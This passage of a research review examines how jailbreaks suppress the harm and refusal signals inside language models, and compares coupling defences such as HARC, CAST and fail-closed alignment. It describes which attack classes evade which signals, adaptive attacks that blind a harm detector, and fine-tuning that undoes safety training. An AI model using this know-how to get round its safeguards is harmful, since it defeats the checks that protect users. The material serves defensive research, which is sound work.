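# Should a language model's internal safety mechanisms be coupled or kept independent to resist jailbreaks?

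## How a model recognises harm and how it refuses

A large language model produces text by continuing the text it is given. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to answer a request it would ordinarily refuse. Jailbreaks still succeed after years of safety training. In some cases, the model's internal activity marks the request as harmful, but the model answers it anyway.

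In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) put harmful requests from two standard collections to four open models (whose weights anyone can download and inspect), first plainly and then inside a roleplay. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the collection, but only 0% to 10.4% inside the roleplay. The researchers had also written a harmless counterpart for every request. In three of the models, they took the requests that roleplay had turned from refused to answered and compared the internal activity for the harmful and harmless versions. Over the words of the request, the difference between the two kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the strength it had without roleplay, which suggests that the fiction had not disguised the harm. At the point where the answer begins, only 0.09 to 0.14 of the difference remained.

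A refusal has two parts, recognising the harm and declining. An attack can stop a model from declining even when it still recognises the harm. To prevent this, some researchers would tie the two parts more closely together, but others warn against making safety mechanisms depend on one another.

### Activations, token positions and directions

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Two kinds of component produce that output. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network works on each token by itself.

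In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the third word of a request cannot contain anything about the tenth. The last token of the user's instruction is the first position at which the model can process the whole instruction. The chat template then adds a few tokens, which are fixed markers that end the user's turn and begin the model's. These markers have no content of their own, but the model computes on them as it does on any other token. Much of what follows depends on the difference between the last instruction token and the template tokens after it.

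Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of activations: the further a vector lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. The usual way to find such a direction is a difference of means. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation *h(x)* for each prompt *x* at one chosen layer and one chosen token position, average within each set, and subtract:

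$$
\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)
$$

The result **r** is a vector. Researchers can measure how far a new prompt's activation extends along it. They can also add a multiple of **r** to the activations while the model runs (steering) to test whether the direction influences behaviour, or subtract the activations' component along **r** (ablation) to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

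The harm signal is the part of a model's internal activity that represents a request or an answer as harmful, and the refusal signal is the part that leads the model to decline. An attack suppresses either signal by lowering it.

### One direction for refusal

In 2024 it was not clear that models recognise harm and refuse requests through separate mechanisms. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. The difference between the two averages at each layer and token gave a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when erased and caused them when added, while changing the model's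 other behaviour least.

Erasing that single direction at all layers and token positions sharply reduced refusals across 100 harmful instructions that the models had almost always refused before. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction barely changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, though accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell.

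Later work supports the finding, with qualifications. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment on eight models. Adding each model's own direction while it read neutral text raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random directions of the same size moved it by 0.02 at most. Other work has found more than one refusal direction in a single model. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are also harder to steer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, on 100 harmful instructions that it always refused. Steering against refusal made the model comply in 39% to 43% of cases when its original reasoning was left in place, in 70% when the reasoning was removed, and in 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering, which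 shows that its refusals depended partly on the written reasoning.

Arditi and colleagues called the vector a "refusal direction" because of its effect, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method could not distinguish between these possibilities because the models refused the harmful prompts in the sample and answered the harmless ones. The subtraction therefore combined the difference in harmfulness and the difference in refusal into one vector.

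There was already a hint that recognising harm and refusing might be separate processes. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix, a type of optimised attack, reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. Andy Zou and others had earlier found that attacks of this type barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. These results are easier to reconcile if harm and refusal are two signals rather than one.

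### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. They started from the observation that a model refused harmful instructions much less often when the template markers after the instruction were missing. Part of the refusal process seemed to happen at those markers, after the model had read the whole request. So they compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the prompt.

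To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed cases in which the two disagree, which occur when a model makes a mistake. They sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreak involved, into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. They used the first two groups as reference clusters and tested where the other two, the mistakes, fell relative to them.

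At the last token of the instruction, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered lay near the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused lay near the harmless ones it answered. At the end of the prompt, the activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, so each of these mistakes lay near the requests that got the same response. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a further check that included the neighbouring tokens. Of the tokens checked, only the last token of the instruction had both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in all the models.

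The clustering evidence is correlational, and the same summary raises an objection to it. The later position may also encode harm, and the model may answer some harmful requests because it has misjudged them as harmless by that position. Clustering alone cannot rule this out, so the conclusion depends mostly on the steering experiments.

For those, Zhao and colleagues computed one direction at each position. According to their slides, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Yet steering along either one made models refuse harmless instructions. This is expected if the harm signal normally leads to refusal, but it means that this behaviour doesn't distinguish the two directions.

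The reply inversion test distinguishes the harm direction from the refusal direction by making recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words. The test follows an instruction with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Asked about baking a cake, a model answers "No". Adding the harm direction changes the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should also have changed the answer to "Certainly".

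When asked in the same test whether a request for bomb-making instructions could cause harm, the model answers "Certainly". Steering against the harm direction changes the answer to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction. The second result is ambiguous on its own, because the refusal direction might have changed the model's judgement of harm or only made a negative word more likely. Zhao and colleagues favour the latter explanation, and the cake example supports them. If they are right, the refusal direction may carry a tendency to produce words of refusal more than a decision to decline, since "No" in this test answers the question rather than declining it.

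Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts on harm, by how near each lay to the harmful or harmless cluster at the first position, and on refusal, by how near it lay to the refused or answered cluster at the second. The prompts scored low on refusal overall, but some scored about as high on harm as a harmful request should. Chua, Wu and colleagues found in *HARC* (2026) that other classes of attack lower the harm signal instead, or lower both.

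The harm signal also remained largely unchanged when a model was retrained to accept harmful instructions, even though the model's behaviour reversed. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose using the signal in a separate detector, Latent Guard. They also found that harm directions varied more across categories of risk than refusal directions did. A model may thus use more signals to recognise harm than to refuse, which would leave an attacker fewer signals to suppress when targeting refusal.

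### How strong the link between them is

The same dissociation appears with other methods. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to score requests for harm. Under a prefill attack, refusals by the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100 in 100 harmful requests to 3. The requests it answered scored 0.975 for harm, those it refused scored 0.966, and harmless ones scored 0.055. Kwon points out that the attack could not have changed these scores, because they are taken when the model has read the request and the attack acts only after that. The experiment was still needed to show that harmful requests scored high in the first place.

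Kwon's other results show more directly that the harm signal pushes the model towards refusal, but that the attack has a stronger effect. Under a weakened form of the attack, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The probe's score predicted which requests it refused, though only moderately well (0.63 to 0.72 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Putting the harm direction back while the model wrote its answer restored refusal in 48% of cases, against 14% for a random direction of equal size.

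Chowdhury and colleagues got a similar result by adding back the internal difference that roleplay had removed, just before the answer begins. In the best settings, the model again refused every request. That refusal rate is optimistic because they found this method and tested it on the same requests. They are also cautious about cause. Their measurements show that the difference is strong at one position and weak at the next, but do not identify a mechanism that carries it across.

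All these models write from left to right. Diffusion language models, which instead refine a whole passage in repeated passes, appear to behave similarly. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the internal state of the response in such models. Its median score was 0.9984 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.0079 for harmless requests that it refused, so it was clearly detecting more than an approaching refusal. But a tenth of those harmless refusals scored above 0.917, so some information about refusal had probably leaked into the signal.

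Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, formalise the gap between recognising harm and refusing. Ideally, whether a model answers or refuses a harmful input would depend only on the input's harmful meaning. They define refusal-escape directions as small changes to an input that shift the model towards answering without changing the harmful meaning it recognises. Under their assumptions, some sources of these directions lie in fixed parts of the architecture and must be cancelled by the same components that produce useful answers to harmless requests, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. One of these assumptions is that a model's sensitivity to harmful meaning occupies a well-defined subspace near each input.

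How to repair a model depends on which signal has failed. If the harm signal is intact but unused, the repair should target the link between the signal and the model's behaviour. If the attack has degraded the harm signal, the model needs more or better safety data. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish the two cases, because the model answers in both.

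### How researchers score attacks and defences

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. Early studies identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses refusals that are worded differently. When Yang and colleagues checked this method against human labels on 50 replies from their reasoning model, it caught only 36% of the refusals. Most studies now also have a second model judge the content. The success rate also depends on how the model is set up. Arditi and colleagues' intervention on Llama 2 7B succeeded 22.6% of the time with the developer's standing instructions in place and 79.9% without them.

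A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so researchers also measure false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. The test set XSTest contains harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Changing a model's internal signals can increase false refusals. One of the edits that Chowdhury and colleagues used to restore refusal under roleplay also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in a Llama model and by 87.4 in a Gemma model.

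Many evaluations test a defence against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that predate it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the particular defence. A low success rate on fixed prompts is weak evidence that a defence will resist adaptive attacks, since an attacker who can study the defence will look for what it misses.

### Two meanings of coupling

The debate borrows from two fields that use the word "coupling" differently. Applied to a language model, it means here a functional link: training or wiring the model so that activity in one safety signal brings about refusal. Designers add such a link on purpose. (Chua and colleagues also call the harm and refusal directions "coupled" at layers where the two vectors point in similar directions. That is a statement about geometry, and two vectors can lie close together without either signal triggering anything.)

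Safety engineers use the term "coupling factor" for a shared condition that lets one cause affect several components, and they consider it a defect. If two alarms share a power supply, for example, both fail when the supply fails, which engineers call a common-cause failure. To guard against this, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends building two protective channels on different technologies, signal paths or power sources. Two safeguards are independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether a functional link inside a model also creates a coupling factor in the engineers' sense.

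The harm signal and the refusal signal arise inside one network, from the same weights and the same training. Developers can put further safeguards around that network, such as a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a defence that combined text filters, a safety classifier and probes, among other layers. Probes are also separate classifiers, but they read the protected model's activations, so an attack that suppresses the harm signal there can mislead them too.

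Chua and colleagues propose training the model so that the harm signal triggers refusal, whether the harm appears in the request or only in the answer as the model writes it. To succeed, an attack would then have to suppress both the harm signal and the refusal signal.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that several alignment techniques protect better than one only to the extent that they fail under different conditions. Applied to safety mechanisms inside a model, their argument favours mechanisms that share as few causes of failure as possible, because coupled mechanisms may fail together.

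## Training a model so that recognising harm triggers refusal

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is a fine-tuning method, meaning that it further trains an already trained model. Chua and colleagues designed it after measuring how three classes of jailbreak affect the harm and refusal signals.

### What each class of attack suppresses

They worked mainly with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed the harm and refusal directions at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They then measured how far the model's activations extended along each direction on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded. For Llama, they report layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are nearly at right angles.

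Persona attacks, in which the model plays a character, left the harm signal high in Llama and lowered the refusal signal. Rewriting attacks, which rephrase the request, pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless prompts but left the refusal signal active. Requests disguised as code lowered both signals, so the model's activations resembled those for a harmless prompt.

The result for rewriting attacks fits poorly with the theory behind HARC. These attacks succeeded although the refusal signal was active at the end of the prompt, so an active signal does not guarantee a refusal. The pattern is also less clear in Qwen, where persona and rewriting prompts both scored moderate to high on both signals. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* provides some outside support for persona attacks. In its experiments, requests that the models still refused inside a roleplay kept more of the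 internal difference between harmful and harmless versions than requests they no longer refused. The gap persisted when the researchers measured both groups against a common reference and left out the smallest groups, though it is only a correlation.

Chua and colleagues then looked at the answer as the model writes it. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. (To get harmful answers from a model that refuses, they erased its refusal direction.) Two subtractions gave two more directions, each scaled to length 1:

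$$
v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad
v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}
$$

Under persona and rewriting attacks, both signals rose during the answer to about the level of an ordinary harmful answer. Under code disguise they rose only moderately. So in the first two cases the harm signal returns while the model is producing the harmful text, but the model has already begun to comply and continues. Chua and colleagues read each class of attack at the token where its signal peaked, so the results somewhat overstate the signal's strength and don't show how long it stays high.

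### The training objective

HARC trains the model to raise both signals together on harmful inputs, so that either one leads to refusal. It does this at the end of the prompt and during the answer. Training at the prompt alone would miss attacks that hide their harm until the answer.

At a chosen layer, the method measures each signal as the cosine between the model's activation and the relevant direction:

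$$
p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{inst}}, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = \cos(h_{\text{post}}, v_{\text{ref}})
$$

Here *h*<sub>inst</sub> is the activation at the last instruction token and *h*<sub>post</sub> the activation at the template token after it. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model departs from the desired behaviour. On a harmful prompt the loss is

$$
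L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})
$$

with the margin *m* set to 0.5. This is a hinge loss: each term is zero once its cosine reaches the margin, and below the margin it equals the shortfall. On a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive activity along either direction:

$$
L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})
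$$

The same two formulas apply to the answer, with the average activation over its first 32 tokens and the two response directions.

Two further terms act on the text the model produces. One teaches it to write an explicit refusal when the request is harmful. The other, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original model's on harmless requests, and so penalises any change in ordinary behaviour. The total is

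$$
L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{response}} + L_{\text{refusal text}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}}
$$

The preservation term has ten times the weight of the others because Chua and colleagues consider ordinary capability the easiest thing to damage in fine-tuning. They also keep the model's original parameters fixed and train added ones, equal to about 1% of the model's size, for 4,000 steps.

The method applies the coupling terms only at layers where harm and refusal are distinct and where each concept looks similar in the prompt and in the answer. It scores every layer, apart from a few at either end, by multiplying four quantities:

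$$
\text{score} = \big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}}, v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}})|
$$

The score is the product of four factors, so a layer that does badly on any one of them gets a low score overall. Training starts with the two highest-scoring layers and expands to four over the first 1,000 steps. The selected layers were 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen.

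Training changes the activations, so directions taken from the original model gradually stop matching them. The method therefore recomputes all four directions from the current model every 200 steps, mixes 30% of each new direction with 70% of the old one, and rescores the layers.

This loss raises the harm and refusal signals separately on the same inputs, without making refusal depend on harm. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling comes about indirectly, over many steps. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers and the layers after them, and persona and rewriting prompts in Llama moved into the region that plain harmful prompts occupy. This shows that the two signals now rise together on those prompts, but showing that the harm signal causes refusal would require raising it alone in the trained model and checking whether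 the model refuses. The results are also consistent with the two directions merging into one, in which case an attacker may need to suppress only one signal instead of two.

### Results by attack

Chua and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests for each of four attacks. GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (complies fully), and they rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this average grade an attack success rate, but it is not the share of requests that succeeded. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers complied fully and the rest declined, or that every answer gave general information with a warning.

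| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.605 → 0.047 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.647 → 0.095 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.208 → 0.013 |
| Code disguise | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |
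| **Mean of the four attacks** | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.523 → 0.148 |
| False refusals, XSTest | 0.109 → 0.035 | 0.091 → 0.026 | 0.048 → 0.065 | 0.004 → 0.035 |
| False refusals, CoCoNot | 0.074 → 0.081 | 0.094 → 0.042 | 0.020 → 0.074 | 0.027 → 0.148 |
| Capability, mean of five tests | 0.668 → 0.670 | 0.714 → 0.717 | 0.793 → 0.795 | 0.798 → 0.785 |

Three of the four attacks nearly stopped working, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction-following and conversation hardly changed. False refusals mostly fell in the two small models but rose on both test sets in the two large ones. After training, Qwen-2.5-72B refused about 15% of the harmless requests in CoCoNot, up from under 3%.

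These results don't include the persona attack from the diagnosis, for which Chua and colleagues report only the change in internal activity. Coupling should help most against this attack, because it is the clearest example of a harm signal that fails to produce a refusal.

The attack prompts also came from each attack's published collection, so nobody had optimised them against HARC. Chua and colleagues say they tested no adaptive attacks, and that such tests are necessary before making strong claims about deployment. An attacker who knew the method could target the coupled directions or the trained layers.

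Chua and colleagues compared HARC with six baselines, and HARC's mean score was not the lowest. One baseline was the unmodified model. Another, refusal training, used the same data as HARC but only the loss on refusal text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the safe answer in each pair. Circuit Breakers and RepBend both change the model's internal representation of harmful inputs, and CAST adds a refusal direction while the model runs.

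| | Llama: attacks | Llama: false refusals | Llama: capability | Qwen: attacks | Qwen: false refusals | Qwen: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.714 |
| Refusal training | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.647 | 0.257 | 0.339 | 0.630 |
| Preference training | 0.067 | 0.488 | 0.645 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.666 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.701 |
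| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.551 | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.559 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.717 |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.660 | 0.260 | 0.057 | 0.711 |

RepBend beat HARC on attacks in both models by refusing nearly everything. Preference training also beat HARC on Llama, but it refused almost half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Circuit Breakers was the closest rival on Llama, coming within 0.03 of HARC on attacks while leaving false refusals on XSTest about the same. It did far worse on Qwen, but Chua and colleagues had trouble training it there. The published settings for Llama barely worked on Qwen, and a longer run with stronger settings still gave only a partial reduction. HARC's lead on Qwen may therefore be partly due to Circuit Breakers being badly fitted to that model.

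### How much of the gain comes from coupling

To measure what each part of the loss contributes, Chua and colleagues trained versions of the model with parts removed and tested them on three of the attacks, leaving out nested fiction. On Llama, the original model averaged 0.492. Training on refusal text with the preservation term but no coupling lowered this to 0.233, and adding both coupling terms lowered it to 0.120. On Qwen, the figures were 0.631, 0.400 and 0.173. Refusal training with the preservation term therefore accounts for about 70% of the improvement on Llama and half of it on Qwen, and coupling accounts for the rest.

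The preservation term also accounts for most of the drop in false refusals. Refusal training alone left Llama refusing 23.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Adding the preservation term cut this to 6.5%, and then adding coupling cut it to 3.5%.

The case for coupling at both positions is weaker than the diagnosis implies. On Llama, coupling at the prompt alone scored 0.120 on the three attacks (lower is better), coupling in the answer alone scored 0.113, and coupling at both scored 0.120. On Qwen, the prompt-only version (0.147) did better than the full method (0.173). The full method had the lowest rate of false refusals, though on Llama its margin over the prompt-only version was about one request in the test set. These results come from single training runs. Chua and colleagues repeated the full method with three random seeds and found little variation, but they did not repeat the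 partial versions.

### Why code-disguised requests barely improve

Most of the jailbreaks that still succeed after training disguise the request as code. On Llama, training lowered the score for these requests only from 0.350 to 0.290, and their activations still lay among those of harmless prompts.

Chua and colleagues explain this by the size of the training signal. A code-disguised request produces activations almost at right angles to both directions, and they argue that the loss then has almost nothing to amplify. As a statement about this loss, that is wrong. The gradient of a cosine *p* with respect to the activation *h* has size

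$$
\frac{\sqrt{1-p^2}}{\lVert h\rVert}
$$

which is greatest when the two vectors are at right angles. If the training data had included code-disguised requests with the label "harmful", the loss would have pushed hard on them.

A more likely explanation is that the training data did not include code-disguised requests. The harmful examples came from the public training set for Circuit Breakers, and a check for overlap found none of the code-disguised test prompts in it. The model learned to raise both signals on inputs it represents much like those examples. But it represents a code-disguised request much like a harmless one, and the loss keeps both signals low on harmless inputs. Plain refusal training did even worse, raising the score for code disguise from 0.350 to 0.455 on Llama.

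Chua and colleagues are right on the wider point that HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that the model already has. Coupling can use the moderate signal that appears while the model writes its answer, and on Llama the answer-only version brought code disguise down to 0.220. On Qwen, where that signal is weaker, it reached only 0.330. Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions, and they regard the case in which both the request and the answer look harmless to the model as an open problem.

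A single harm direction may also capture too little of what a model represents about harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes an experiment on the open model OLMo-3 that patched a growing number of components of its harm-related activity and measured the effect on its refusals and its judgements of whether requests were harmful. Patching only the component closest to harm had almost no effect (0.05 for judgement, 0.03 for refusal). With more components, the effect on judgement reached 0.66, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.25. In OLMo-3, information about harm is spread over several dimensions, and refusal uses only part of it. HARC uses one harm direction for the prompt and one for the answer, so it could leave much of this information unconnected to refusal.

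### Later training can weaken the coupling

Adding preference training after HARC gave the best result on Llama, a mean score of 0.015, and reduced the score for code disguise from 0.290 to 0.060. But it also raised false refusals from 3.5% to 10.0% on XSTest and from 8.1% to 19.5% on CoCoNot.

On Qwen the same step nearly doubled the mean score, from 0.133 to 0.260. The score for code disguise improved there too, from 0.340 to 0.190, but scores rose for rewriting attacks (from 0.140 back up to 0.350), persuasion (0.040 to 0.270) and nested fiction (0.010 to 0.230). The combined result lies between HARC alone and preference training alone (0.324). The second round of training may have overwritten part of what the first had built, although it lasted only about 190 steps and was meant to make the model safer.

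An attacker who can retrain the model can undo HARC. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama model on harmful requests with harmful answers, and after about 160 examples it behaved like the original. Undoing Circuit Breakers took about 400. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to HARC altering only a small region of activation space, which spares the model's other abilities but also leaves an attacker little to reverse. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. A company avoids this attack if it offers its model only through its own interface and does not let customers fine-tune it.

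### Switching refusal on with a detector

A developer can couple harm recognition to refusal without retraining the model, by monitoring the harm signal while the model runs and adding the refusal direction to its activations whenever the signal is high. The link is then an explicit rule in the software around the model.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the version known as CAST. It changes an activation *h* as follows:

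$$
h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\cdot \alpha \cdot v
$$

The vector *c* represents a type of request, such as harmful requests, and *v* is the refusal direction. The similarity term measures how closely *h* lines up with *c*. The function *f* equals 1 when the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets how strongly *v* is added. Once *f* equals 1, the method adds *v* at every later step of the answer. A search over the training data determines the threshold, the layer to check, and whether harmful requests lie above or below the threshold at that layer.

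On harmful requests without jailbreaks, CAST raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, a lightly safety-trained model, from 19.3% to 83.3%, while its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Qwen 1.5's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 45.8% to 90.7%. Against jailbreaks, Chua and colleagues found that CAST lowered Llama's mean score only from 0.430 to 0.355 and considerably reduced its capability. But they used the strength and layers from the published demonstration for both models, so better tuning might improve the results.

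Several later methods follow the same plan. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of the push using both the harm and the refusal direction, and SafeSwitch, in which a probe turns the refusal mechanism on. The most detailed test is by Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. Their probe reads the prompt once. If it classifies the prompt as harmful, the system adds the refusal direction throughout the answer, and otherwise the model runs unchanged. They tried this on transformers, the usual design for language models, and on other designs such as Falcon-Mamba, which carries information from token to token in a running state and has no attention. A guard model judged the share of answers that were unsafe:

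| | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0% → 5.0% | 28.0% → 2.0% | 96.0% → 15.0% |
| Persona | 81.5% → 30.0% | 0.5% → 0.0% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% → 16.5% | 19.5% → 1.0% | 96.5% → 81.5% |

The detector reduces refusals of harmless requests. With the push always on, Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of harmless requests that sound harmful. When the detector controlled the push, the model refused 12%, the same as with no defence. The comparison favours the detector because it was trained on requests of the same kind.

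The push itself proved less useful, because once the detector had fired, using the model's own refusal signal brought no gain over a fixed refusal message. Bosco and Srinivasan compared their system with a much simpler one, in which the same detector triggers the fixed message and the model writes nothing. The two did equally well against the attack and refused almost equally often on a hard set of harmless requests (46.3% with the push, 47.5% with the fixed message).

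The model does not always carry the refusal through. Under the persona attack, 169 of 200 answers from the protected Falcon-Mamba opened with a disclaimer, but in some the model then returned to the persona and complied. On Mistral, the push made the persona attack more successful. Suppressing a separate persona direction at the same time cut the attack's success rate on Falcon-Mamba to 17.5%, but this failed on two other designs. The table's figures are for 64-token answers. At 256 tokens, the success rate under prefix injection rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, most of the text was garbled, and no strength of push both stopped the attack and kept the answers readable. A fixed refusal message stays readable and does not drift into compliance.

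Bosco and Srinivasan did test adaptive attacks, and the detector was the weak point. On Mistral, an attack optimised against the push raised the success rate from 3.7% to 15.3% when a detector controlled the push, but the rate was only 2.3% when the push was always on. On Falcon-Mamba, an attack optimised against the detector stopped it from firing on any harmful prompt and raised the success rate from 6.7% to 95.0%. A revised detector that gives most weight to the most harmful-looking tokens fired on all of those prompts, and on all prompts from a further attack optimised against it.

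Even a fixed attack can evade a harm detector. In RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the detector flagged every plain harmful request but none of the same requests inside a widely known persona prompt. A detector transferred from Llama also missed the requests inside the persona prompt. Chua and colleagues concluded that persona attacks leave the harm signal intact in Llama, but in RWKV-6 a persona attack suppressed it, so which signal an attack suppresses depends on the model as well as the attack.

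## Building several refusal pathways into one model

HARC is designed to strengthen a single link between recognising harm and refusing. An alternative design gives the model several ways to refuse, so that if an attack suppresses one, the others still work. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call this fail-closed alignment, after systems that deny access when a part breaks. They argue that ordinary chat models fail open, because losing a single refusal direction is enough to make them answer harmful requests.

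Earlier work had found more than one refusal direction in a single model, but the remaining directions provided little backup when one was erased. Coalson and Hong repeated Arditi and colleagues' erasure test on four models, which then gave harmful answers to between 60.0% and 92.0% of plain harmful requests. All six classes of jailbreak they tried also lowered activity along the direction erased in that test, by up to 83%.

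A further test suggests that this suppression causes the failures. In a version of Gemma2-9B with extra refusal training, one attack that disguises the text of a request succeeded 82.0% of the time and lowered activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored the direction while the model wrote its answer, the attack never succeeded. Using a random vector of the same size instead left the attack's success rate at 80.0%.

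### Ten rounds of removal and retraining

The method repeats three steps ten times. In round *k*, it first searches for a direction **r**<sub>*k*</sub> that controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from a difference of means, then optimises the vector so that adding it causes refusals and erasing it stops them.

The second step builds an operator that erases every direction found so far. Place **r**<sub>1</sub> to **r**<sub>*k*</sub> side by side in a matrix, and compute a matrix *Q<sub>k</sub>* whose columns have length 1, lie at right angles to each other and span the same space. The operator then changes each activation *h* as follows:

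$$
\text{MFA}_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h
$$

The product *Q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*h* measures how far *h* extends along each column of *Q<sub>k</sub>*. Multiplying the result by *Q<sub>k</sub>* turns it back into a vector, and subtracting that vector from *h* leaves only the part at right angles to all *k* directions. With one direction, this is the ablation Arditi and colleagues used.

The third step retrains the model to refuse with the operator switched on at every layer and token position. For a harmful prompt *x* and a refusal *y*, the loss is

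$$
L_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \text{MFA}_k\big)
$$

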